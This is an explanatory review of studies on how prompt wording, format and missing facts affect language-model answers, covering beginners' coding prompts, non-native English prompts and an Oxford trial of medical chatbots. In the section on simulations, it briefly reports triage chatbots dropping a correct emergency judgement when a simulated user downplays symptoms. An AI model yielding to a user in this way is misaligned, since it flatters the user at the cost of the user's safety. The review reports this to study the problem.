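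Repetition can still help, at least with models that answer without reasoning first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested giving a model the same prompt twice in a row. This clearly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and clearly lowered it in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97% on one task designed for the study. Yang's advice was to repeat one instruction, such as "be succinct", rather than the whole prompt, but the results support the general point that repetition that would annoy a person can help a model. Reluctance to repeat instructions probably matters much less with reasoning models.

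Some people now have a chatbot write their prompts, which was hardly an option for the participants in 2022. *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts* (2026) observed people using programs that generate 3D models from written descriptions. Casual users often had ChatGPT draft or refine the description, while professionals mostly wrote and revised their own. Many of these programs charge credits for each attempt, which discouraged casual users in particular from experimenting. ChatGPT can help such users with the instruction gap by supplying terms that a 3D program responds to. It can't settle what the object should look like if the user hasn't decided, and it doesn't have any measurements or other facts that the user leaves out.

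## Beginning programmers: missing vocabulary or missing information

When a prompt asks for a program, software can score the result without human judgement by running it on inputs with known answers. Researchers can therefore see which of a person's prompts worked and what changed between attempts. They have used this evidence to compare two explanations of why beginners' prompts fail. Beginners may not know the technical words that a model trained on experts' code responds to, or they may leave out facts that the model needs.

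### Taking over the judging

Writing a program with a model involves describing the task, judging the code that comes back, and editing the description if the code is wrong. The editing is hard to study in ordinary use because people who accept a faulty program never reach that step. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) used software to judge the code. They recruited 120 students, 40 each from Northeastern University, Oberlin College and Wellesley College, who had passed one introductory programming course and taken no others.

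Each student worked on 8 of 48 small problems adapted from those courses. For each problem, the student saw the name of a function (a piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) and several inputs with their correct outputs. The problems had no written descriptions because students might have copied them. The student typed a description of what the function should do, and a website sent it with the function's name to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The website then ran the code Codex wrote on the examples and showed the student any that failed. The student could edit the description and try again or move on. The researchers had checked beforehand that Codex could solve each problem from a good description.

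Only 24% of all submissions produced a working program, but students eventually solved 57% of the problems. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26. The students had passed a course that required them to write code for problems like these.

*StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,749 prompts from 80 students in this experiment, enough to calculate separate success rates for describing and editing. Of 637 first descriptions, 187 (29%) worked. Of the 450 that failed, students got 185 (41%) to work by editing.

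The experiment has no success rate for judging code, but students said at the end of each problem whether they thought the code was correct. About 9% of the programs they called correct had failed a test, even though the results were on the screen. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, studied this step directly with 32 beginners and concluded that understanding generated code is a barrier in itself. A beginner working without ready-made tests would probably solve fewer than 57% of these problems. People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot are in a similar position, since they get no sign that the answer has failed.

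### What the students thought was wrong

Many students blamed the model for not understanding good descriptions. When Nguyen and colleagues asked the 120 students how they imagined it worked, 46 said it picked out keywords, in some cases to look up matching code in a kind of dictionary. These students thought it was important to use programming terms.

One student reported having more control after using "computerized words", for example by telling the model that the function returns something. The student had previously forgotten to mention this, so the new word also supplied a missing fact. The student's experience therefore fits both explanations, missing vocabulary and missing information.

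Practice within the session didn't measurably help, as students did about as well on a problem when it came first as when it came last. Those with programming experience outside the course wrote better prompts. This again fits both explanations, since experience teaches both the terms and what a program has to specify. Growing up in a household without English made no reliable difference, though everyone in the study attended a selective American university that requires fluent English.

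### StudentEval

Most benchmarks for code-writing models contain a single expert description of each problem. StudentEval has at least 14 student descriptions of each, so researchers can compare different ways of asking for the same program. To score a description, Babe and colleagues had a model write 200 programs from it and recorded the share that passed every test.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did best on a standard coding test among the models compared, passed 45% of the time with descriptions that had worked for the student on the first try, and 11% of the time with those that had failed. The first figure is well below 100% partly because the students had used a different model, and partly because some had been lucky. One successful description asked for alternate letters to be capitalised, starting from the first or second letter depending on the length of the word. A person can understand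 it well enough, but another model, StarCoderBase, wrote at least seven programs from it that behaved differently.

Babe and colleagues also looked for words associated with success. Descriptions that mentioned "return" or "list" did better, while those that mentioned "array", a term from other programming languages, may have done slightly worse. This seems to support the vocabulary explanation, though students who know the right word may also know what else to include.

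### Changing the words and keeping the content

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, used StudentEval to test the two explanations. To test the vocabulary explanation, they took each student's first and last prompt for every problem, 953 in all, and marked every reference to any of 12 programming concepts, such as lists, strings (pieces of text) and loops. They then replaced all references to one concept with another term that students used, without changing the rest of the prompt. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". They tried 65 replacements on GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1.

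Lucchetti and colleagues report no reliable gain from replacing students' odd terms with standard ones, a change that should fix many failing prompts if vocabulary were the main obstacle. Their appendix lists two exceptions, both with GPT-4o mini, which did significantly better when the standard terms "list" and "return" replaced the students' own. But 65 replacements on three models make 195 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about five significant improvements.

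Replacing terms with less standard ones sometimes lowered performance. All three models did worse when "set" replaced references to a list, or when "print" replaced references to returning a value. In Python, the language of the course, a set is a different data type from a list. Printing a value displays it on the screen, whereas returning it passes it back to the rest of the program. These replacements changed what the prompt asked for, so they are poor evidence that style affects performance.

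The experiment changed only one concept at a time, and half of the prompts contained three or more technical terms. A prompt with several odd terms might need all of them corrected before it works. Still, if beginners failed mainly because they used the wrong words, some single corrections should have produced large gains.

### One missing fact

To study information, Lucchetti and colleagues had experienced teachers list the facts, or "clues", that a description of each problem should contain. One problem was to calculate a shopping bill from a list of items and a sales tax rate. The first test had six eggs at 0.99, one carton of milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50, with 7% tax:

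(6 × 0.99 + 1 × 1.49 + 2 × 3.50) × 1.07 = 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401

The expected answer was 15.44, so the program had to round to two decimal places. The problem and its missing fact are real, but the prompts in this table are invented to show what different edits do:

| Attempt | Prompt | Result of the first test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply each item's quantity by its price, add up the results, and multiply the sum by 1 plus the tax rate. | 15.4401, fails |
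| 2 | For every item, work out quantity times price. Find the total and then apply the sales tax. | 15.4401, fails |
| 3 | Iterate through the list, compute the product of quantity and price, sum the products, and return the sum times (1 + sales_tax). | 15.4401, fails |
| 4 | Each item is a list with a name, a quantity and a price. Multiply quantity by price, add up the results, and multiply by 1 plus the tax rate. | 15.4401, fails |
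| 5 | Attempt 1, plus: Round the total to two decimal places. | 15.44, passes |

Attempt 3 sounds the most like a programmer's prompt, and attempt 4 is the most detailed of the four failures, but neither mentions rounding. In the experiment, most students solved this problem on their second attempt by mentioning it. Rounding is easy to leave out because people round money without thinking.

### How much the missing facts matter

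Lucchetti and colleagues applied these lists to 290 series of attempts, each by one student on one problem. When the student's last prompt contained every clue, it worked 90% of the time. When at least one was missing, it worked 29% of the time. They then ran the last prompts on newer models, which wrote correct programs at these rates, in per cent:

| Model | All clues present | At least one missing |
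|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86 | 46 |

GPT-4o mini did much better than the Llama models with both incomplete and complete prompts. The gap between scores on complete and incomplete prompts was about 40 points for both GPT-4o mini and the larger Llama model.

Some prompts worked despite a missing clue because the function's name revealed it, or because the student had written the answers to the tests into the prompt. Other prompts were complete but failed because of their wording. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a dictionary, a Python table whose entries are labelled with keys, and said to add an entry "if the key is a planet". The dictionary was called "planets", so the model wrote code that checked only whether each key was in the dictionary, which was true of all of them.

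The evidence on missing information is less direct than the evidence on vocabulary. The researchers changed the students' words experimentally, but they only observed which clues the students included. They also drew up the lists of clues partly by looking at what successful prompts tended to contain, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the lists were made. A more direct test would be to add the missing clue to each failed prompt, change nothing else, and run the prompt again.

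The students' edits provide some evidence of this kind, because they show what happened when the same person changed a prompt. Of the edits that led directly to a working program, 43% added no new clue. That figure includes the 28% that gave more detail about a clue already present and the 11% that were trivial rewrites. Rewording therefore works more often than the title *Substance Beats Style* implies, although a trivial rewrite may succeed just because the model's output is random. The 28% are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes this type of edit in one place as adding detail and in another as rewording without removing detail. The category may therefore mix new information with new wording, which the study set out to separate. When a prompt had fewer than half of its clues, changing the amount of detail in them led to success only 10% of the time.

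### Loops of rewording

Sometimes a student edited a prompt and got a program that failed the tests in the same way as an earlier one. Lucchetti and colleagues call this a cycle. Students who got into a cycle solved the problem 30% of the time, or 14% for the longer cycles, compared with 72% for students who didn't. Harder problems probably produce both more cycles and more failures, so the cycles may not account for the whole difference.

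About 90% of the edits in cycles involved prompts with missing clues. Two thirds of the edits only reworked clues that were already there, and 43% of those changed no detail. One student's first description of the shopping bill left out the rounding and the multiplication of price by quantity. The student changed a few words in the second attempt, and in the third added more about the list, which was already described well enough. In the fourth, the student added the multiplication but then gave up, although other students at the same point succeeded by adding the rounding.

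Students got out of a cycle in 44 cases. They did so by adding a new clue in 13 cases, by adding detail to an existing clue in 20, and by making a trivial edit in only 7.

Rewording a request is reasonable when a person seems to have misunderstood it, and students who think the model works by keywords have a further reason to try other words. The code they get back doesn't clearly correct this belief. Nguyen and colleagues found that most students at some point changed a description and got the same code, which was also the situation in about a fifth of the cases where students gave up. At other times, students resubmitted the same description and got different code. A student who sees both can't easily tell whether an edit had any effect.

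The missing fact is often visible in the tests, as it is with 15.44, but students don't always look there. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied more than 900 students in an introductory course who wrote prompts for programming problems. When a prompt failed, the students focused more on clarifying what they meant and rereading the problem than on examining the test cases or stepping through the generated code.

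More training may not remove the habit. In *Interactions with Prompt Problems* (2024), computer science graduate students did a similar task with ChatGPT. Many began with prompts too vague to solve the problem, and when the code failed, they asked ChatGPT to fix it instead of looking for the cause. The analysis covered only 15 students' conversations.

### Whether newer models infer the missing detail

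The newest models that Lucchetti and colleagues ran on student prompts date from 2024. For later models, the closest evidence comes from standard programming problems with information removed. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested three models on 378 short Python problems, using versions of the descriptions that each omitted one or more requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79.7% of the problems with the full descriptions and 39.1% with the incomplete ones. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 75.8% to 32.7%. Because this experiment varies the information, it supports the missing-information explanation more directly than the observations of students do. However, experts' descriptions with parts removed may differ from what beginners write.

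Claude still solved about two fifths of the incomplete problems, so it can often fill a gap correctly. It may have memorized some answers, though, because these problems have been public for years. But some details can't be inferred. One of the original problems asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude's programs always returned the largest number, which is a sensible reading, but the tests required the largest whole number.

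Asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers often fails to reveal such guesses. Richter and Papadakis had each model write ten programs for every problem. For 66% of the incomplete descriptions, all ten of Claude's programs gave the same results on the test inputs. For 32% of the incomplete descriptions, all ten of GPT-4.1 mini's programs agreed and were wrong. Giving Claude ten tries instead of one raised its chance of producing at least one correct program only from 39.1% to 45.9%.

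A model could ask about the missing detail instead of guessing. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1 mini. It asked a question whenever the programs it wrote disagreed, and a second model that knew the correct solution played the user. Its score on the incomplete problems rose from 32.7% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it reached with full descriptions. When all its programs made the same wrong assumption, there was no disagreement to trigger a question. A real beginner might also answer less accurately than a simulated user that knows the solution.

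Models that decide for themselves when to ask also miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents that manage servers and software releases. They tended to ask when an instruction didn't specify which of several failed machines it meant, because they could see the candidates. When the purpose of the instruction was very vague, they tended to guess or to stop without asking. The shopping bill is probably one of the harder cases, since a description that never mentions rounding still looks complete.

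Examples in the prompt can supply a fact that the description leaves out. Richter and Papadakis also used a second set of problems whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. When they made the wording of these vaguer, Claude's score fell by only 5 points, to 87.9%. The two sets differ in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. The students in the 2023 experiment could see such examples, but the website sent the model only their description and the function's name. If the prompt had included the line showing a bill of 15.44, a current model would have had a good chance of working out the rounding.

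## Format and fluency: how much wording alone changes the answer

When students reworded a programming prompt, they often slightly changed the information in it too. Researchers isolate the effect of a prompt's form by writing the same request in several ways and comparing the answers. Some have changed only punctuation and layout, and others grammar, spelling and vocabulary.

### Equivalent formats in 2023

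In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the spacing, punctuation, capital letters and numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tried ten formats per task and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. When a Llama 2 model had to identify the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

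A spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so chance inflates it. Ten equally good formats, each about 70% accurate, would typically show a spread of about 4.5 points on 1,000 questions if their errors were independent. Real formats tend to fail on the same questions, so chance contributes less than that. It may explain part of a typical spread, but it can't explain a spread of 56 points.

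A format that worked well on one model often worked badly on another. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a format, one after the other, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what would happen if the three accuracies were in random order. Someone who finds that one small change helps therefore learns little about what to change next.

### Whether the spread has shrunk

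Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, still found large effects in models from 2024. They put worked examples in the prompt and tried 30 characters as separators between them. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, ranged from 33.0% with question marks to 78.6% with at signs. But the average was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounted for more than half of the variance, so most characters lowered accuracy far less than the question mark did.

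Some of the measured spread comes from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports that differences in accuracy between prompt formats depend strongly on whether the scoring program can read the answer. Answers that a program can't read are also a problem for a developer whose software has to read them, but much less so for a person using a chat window.

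Models that reason before answering seem steadier. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt just asked the question, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third told the model to reply with only a letter. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

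| Model | Plain question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

The large models' scores had little room to vary because they got nearly everything right. But the two small models got about 40% of the questions wrong, and their scores still varied by at most 1.5 points. This suggests that reasoning itself reduces sensitivity to the instruction, although three prompts are a much weaker test than 320 formats.

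Models are also more consistent on tasks they do well. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models under 24 conditions that varied the prompt's wording, the number of examples, stray characters and the randomness of the output. On film reviews, the models were right 95–97% of the time and gave the same answer under all 24 conditions for 81–94% of the reviews. If their errors had been random, that share would have been 33–54%. On harder tasks, the models changed their answers far more often.

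Average results can stay steady across wordings even when individual answers change. A developer with thousands of cases can therefore rely on the average, but it is less useful to someone asking a single question. Hua and colleagues had people check 600 answers from each of six datasets, and all 12 wordings led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a single wording is rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples.

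Format and wording still have large effects on recent models. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. The right answer was yes about half the time. With a prompt that included examples, the model answered yes 98.7% of the time and its accuracy was 53.9%. With a simpler prompt, it answered yes 45.5% of the time and its accuracy recovered. Two Claude models scored above 87% with the original prompt. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which tested calculations about electricity grids, one format change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%.

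The spread has therefore shrunk on tasks that current models do well, but a developer can't assume it will be small on a new task. These studies changed different things on different tasks, so they don't give a single figure for the decline.

### English as a second language

For the public, whether people who write imperfect English get worse answers matters more than separators and colons, which mainly concern developers. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, found that models performed differently on prompts from native and non-native speakers. The bias towards native speakers increased when the model was told, or could infer, which group the writer belonged to.

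Later studies used software to imitate second-language English. *Trans-EnV* (2025) rewrote six standard tests in 38 varieties of English. Performance fell by up to 46.3% with imitation second-language English and by up to 12.5% with dialects. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same software to newer models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 96.8% to between 71.7% and 87.4%, depending on the first language of the imitated writer.

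These drops probably exaggerate the effect of poor English. When Liu and colleagues compared a sample of the rewritten prompts with the originals, only 60–73% had kept both the meaning and the key information, and no model can reliably solve a maths problem that is missing a number. *Trans-EnV* used the same software, so its larger figure may also be exaggerated. Typing errors did less harm, and mild ones lowered GPT-5.2's score only to 95.5%.

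### How the FABLE study worked

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to vary the fluency of requests while keeping their intent. They started from real Chinese requests to chatbots for help with summaries, emails, editing, translation or fiction. A model translated each request into English several times, with instructions that set a level from 1 to 4 for five aspects of fluency, taken from a rubric for grading essays by learners of English. One request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level and "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates" at the highest.

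The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts. The researchers gave a random 5,000 of them to 34 open models. People who checked 100 translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so most, but not all, of the meaning survived.

One model scored the prompts on the rubric, and another rated the overall quality of each response from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The second model received a fluent translation of the request instead of the original prompt, so clumsy English in the prompt couldn't lower the rating directly. Both sets of ratings are rough. The first model's scores correlated at 0.47 with the proficiency labels of 656 learners' texts, and the second's correlated at 0.55 with people's ratings of 100 responses.

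The researchers then estimated how response quality changed with each aspect of the prompt when the others stayed the same, along with the model's size and family and the lengths of the prompt and response. They left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other aspects. As a check, they used three models to compare pairs of prompts with similar meanings but different fluency:

| Aspect of the prompt | What it covers | Link with response quality, 34 models | Link in matched pairs |
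|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and detail of the ideas | Larger | Positive |
| Organisation | Order and coherence | Left out | Close to zero |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words | Smaller | Positive |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence construction | Smaller | Negative |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation and capitals | Larger | Positive |

The three models largely didn't copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but their responses tended to be weaker in content, organisation and vocabulary when the prompt was weak in the same respect. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the gap in quality than higher-level features do. This doesn't fit well with their main analysis, in which mechanics, but not vocabulary, was one of the two aspects most strongly linked with quality.

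Content, the other strong aspect, involves more than wording. The translating model's instructions describe the lowest level as having ideas that are vague, off-topic or insufficient to evaluate, so a prompt at that level contains less information even if its grammar is good.

### How large the gap is

A one-point increase in one aspect of fluency went with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality. The scale has three steps from bottom to top, so the largest gap from a single aspect is

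3 × 0.14 = 0.42 points

To estimate the gap for someone who is weak in all four aspects, the four effects have to be added. One of them is 0.04, one is 0.14, and the other two lie somewhere between, so the sum is between 0.26 and 0.46:

| Difference between two prompts | Gap in response quality (points) |
|---|---|
| One step on one aspect | 0.04–0.14 |
| Bottom to top on one aspect | 0.12–0.42 |
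| One step on all four aspects | 0.26–0.46 |
| Bottom to top on all four aspects | 0.78–1.38 |

The largest gap is therefore about 0.8 to 1.4 points, or 20–35% of the distance between "very poor" and "very good". This assumes the effects are additive and every step has the same effect. Few people would score at the bottom on every aspect, and a fairly competent learner, one step below the top on each, would lose less than half a point.

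For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of 0.21 points. This is a small gain, so the researchers overstate the loss from low fluency when they liken it to using a much less capable model.

People with the weakest written English who still write to the chatbot in English would lose most. Many are probably asking for help because they find writing in English hard, and they may be less able to spot a weak response. Native speakers who spell badly or write vaguely could lose out too, since the model receives only the text. Some second-language users could avoid the problem by writing in their first language, but the study didn't compare the English prompts with the original Chinese ones. Its results may also not apply to speakers of other languages or to the leading commercial models, none of which it tested.

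### Why programming looked different

Lucchetti and colleagues found little benefit from replacing students' odd programming terms with standard ones, whereas prompts with missing facts failed much more often. These results differ from FABLE's partly because of the scoring. A program either passes all its tests or fails, so a slightly clearer prompt often doesn't change the result. FABLE's five-point scale can register a slightly better email, and with 170,000 responses, even an average difference of a few hundredths of a point can be detectable.

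The tasks also differ in how much detail the prompt needs. A shopping bill has one correct total, and a model that isn't told to round it will probably get it wrong. The model can fill many gaps in a request for an email about Chinese food, because either dumplings or noodles would be an acceptable recommendation.

The programming experiment changed the terms for only one concept at a time, while FABLE's translations changed the whole prompt, including how specific it was. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that technical terms and explicit directions were more common in the instructions that got consistently good answers. In their example, "Validate function parameters" sounds more expert than "Check the inputs", but it also specifies what to check, so its advantage may come from the extra information.

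### After the first response

The FABLE study rates only the first response. In a real conversation, the user could ask for a more detailed email or correct a misunderstanding. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens argue that these extra messages are themselves an unfair burden on less fluent users. That is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how many more messages these users would need or whether the emails they finally sent would be worse.

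It also doesn't show which response a learner would prefer, because the model that rated the responses had no information about the person asking. Someone with basic English might reasonably choose a plain email they fully understand over a more polished one.

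## The Oxford medical trial: 1,298 people and three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what people decide to do after consulting a chatbot, which ratings of the chatbot's replies don't show. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 adults in the UK a medical scenario and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or their usual sources of information. They asked participants what might be wrong and what care they needed. The researchers preregistered the trial, setting out its design and analysis in advance.

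Many people now use chatbots this way. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also describes the patient's life and medical history, including details irrelevant to the problem.

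The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a GP, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider.

One group of participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. They didn't know which model they were using. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

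Each response had to include a course of action and the conditions behind that choice. The conditions were marked correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

### What the participants concluded

People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses. The control group's odds of naming one (the ratio of right to wrong answers) were 1.76 times as high, which works out to just under half of responses. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

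The four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. Overall, 43% of responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a real difference of about five percentage points. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

Bean and colleagues write on their project's web page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with chatbots. The trial supports this for naming a condition, but not for choosing what to do. The NHS website is also a strong alternative, and chatbots might compare better in a country without a similar site.

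The participants don't seem to have noticed that the chatbots weren't helping. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend a chatbot to friends or family for medical questions.

### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and the participants' two questions. Separately, they checked which conditions the models had mentioned in the participants' conversations. The results, in per cent, were:

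| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation | Chose the right care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations. That is a loss of 26 points before the participant had anything to judge. At least another 34 points disappeared between the conversation and the final answer:

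69% of conversations × 50% passed on ≈ 34.5% of answers

The share passed on may be below 50%, because some participants probably named a condition they had thought of themselves.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what better prompts would have achieved. If every participant had given the model the full scenario but still passed on only half of its relevant suggestions, about 47% would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as the control group. If the prompts had stayed the same but participants had passed on every relevant suggestion, 69% would have named one. By this estimate, mistakes in judging the reply lowered the result more than poor prompts did. However, the estimate assumes that prompting and judging are independent, and a fuller description would probably also have produced a clearer reply.

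The replies were hard to judge because they mixed good and bad suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Someone picking at random from the models' suggestions would have done almost as well as the participants did.

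The scoring exaggerates this problem somewhat. Participants lost no points for naming wrong conditions, so someone who listed every condition the chatbot had mentioned would have scored about 69%. Narrowing down the list is sensible in real life, but in this trial it could lower a participant's score and never raise it.

Much of the poor performance on choosing a course of action came from the models themselves. Even when given the full scenario, they chose the right care only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who described everything and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

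### Thirty conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes in response to a question from the model. With a sample this small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

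About half of users' first messages were incomplete, a figure that includes conversations that didn't go wrong. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, misreads this figure as the share of mistakes caused by user error.

One participant with the gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion. Like the programming students who forgot to mention rounding, this person probably didn't realise the missing details mattered. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

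The participants' prompts do not account for all of the 26-point loss, because the models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One British participant received part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

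The best-known example is a pair of conversations with GPT-4o about the bleed around the brain. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck so stiff they couldn't look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other wrote that they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever, had a stiff neck and couldn't stand the light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o recommended going to an emergency department immediately.

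Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences," but the two messages differ in content as well as wording. Only the second participant said that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of this kind of bleed. The first message still justified more caution, since GPT-4o's reply to the second participant linked a stiff neck and sensitivity to light with meningitis. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Chance may also have contributed to the difference between the replies.

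### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical models without involving any patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted their results.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, choosing ones about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of about 60%, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored under 20%.

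For the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the scenario and an instruction to act as someone without medical knowledge, then chatted with one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the participants. Over 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants' rates.

A test that is too easy can still be useful if people struggle with the same scenarios as the simulated patients. The researchers therefore fitted a line that predicts people's scores on each scenario from the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients is also ten points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models. For choosing a course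 of action, they were between 0.20 and 0.33. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios, but they rule out a slope close to 1 for naming conditions.

The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

These results cast doubt on safety claims that rest on simulations alone. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides people through flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot followed the flowcharts correctly in 99.1% of 37,200 tests, all with simulated conversations. The Oxford results suggest that this figure would be lower with real users, but they don't show how much lower.

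Simulations are still useful for finding faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested chatbots for triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but tended to abandon that judgement when the simulated user downplayed the symptoms. A developer can fix this without knowing how often real patients downplay symptoms. User ratings would probably not reveal the fault, because someone who has just dismissed a symptom is likely to welcome a reassuring reply.

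Bean and colleagues conclude that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care, and they recommend testing any such system with a varied group of real users before it is released. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

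### Acted symptoms and older models

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may ask about made-up symptoms differently from their own. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone in pain knows where it hurts and has more reason to keep asking than a participant paid £2.25. But they may be frightened, and nobody has written out their symptoms for them. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, and suggested testing models on more realistic cases once they succeed on the invented ones.

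OpenAI responded that it had since phased out the model tested in the trial. It said its newer models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether the people using them would also do better.

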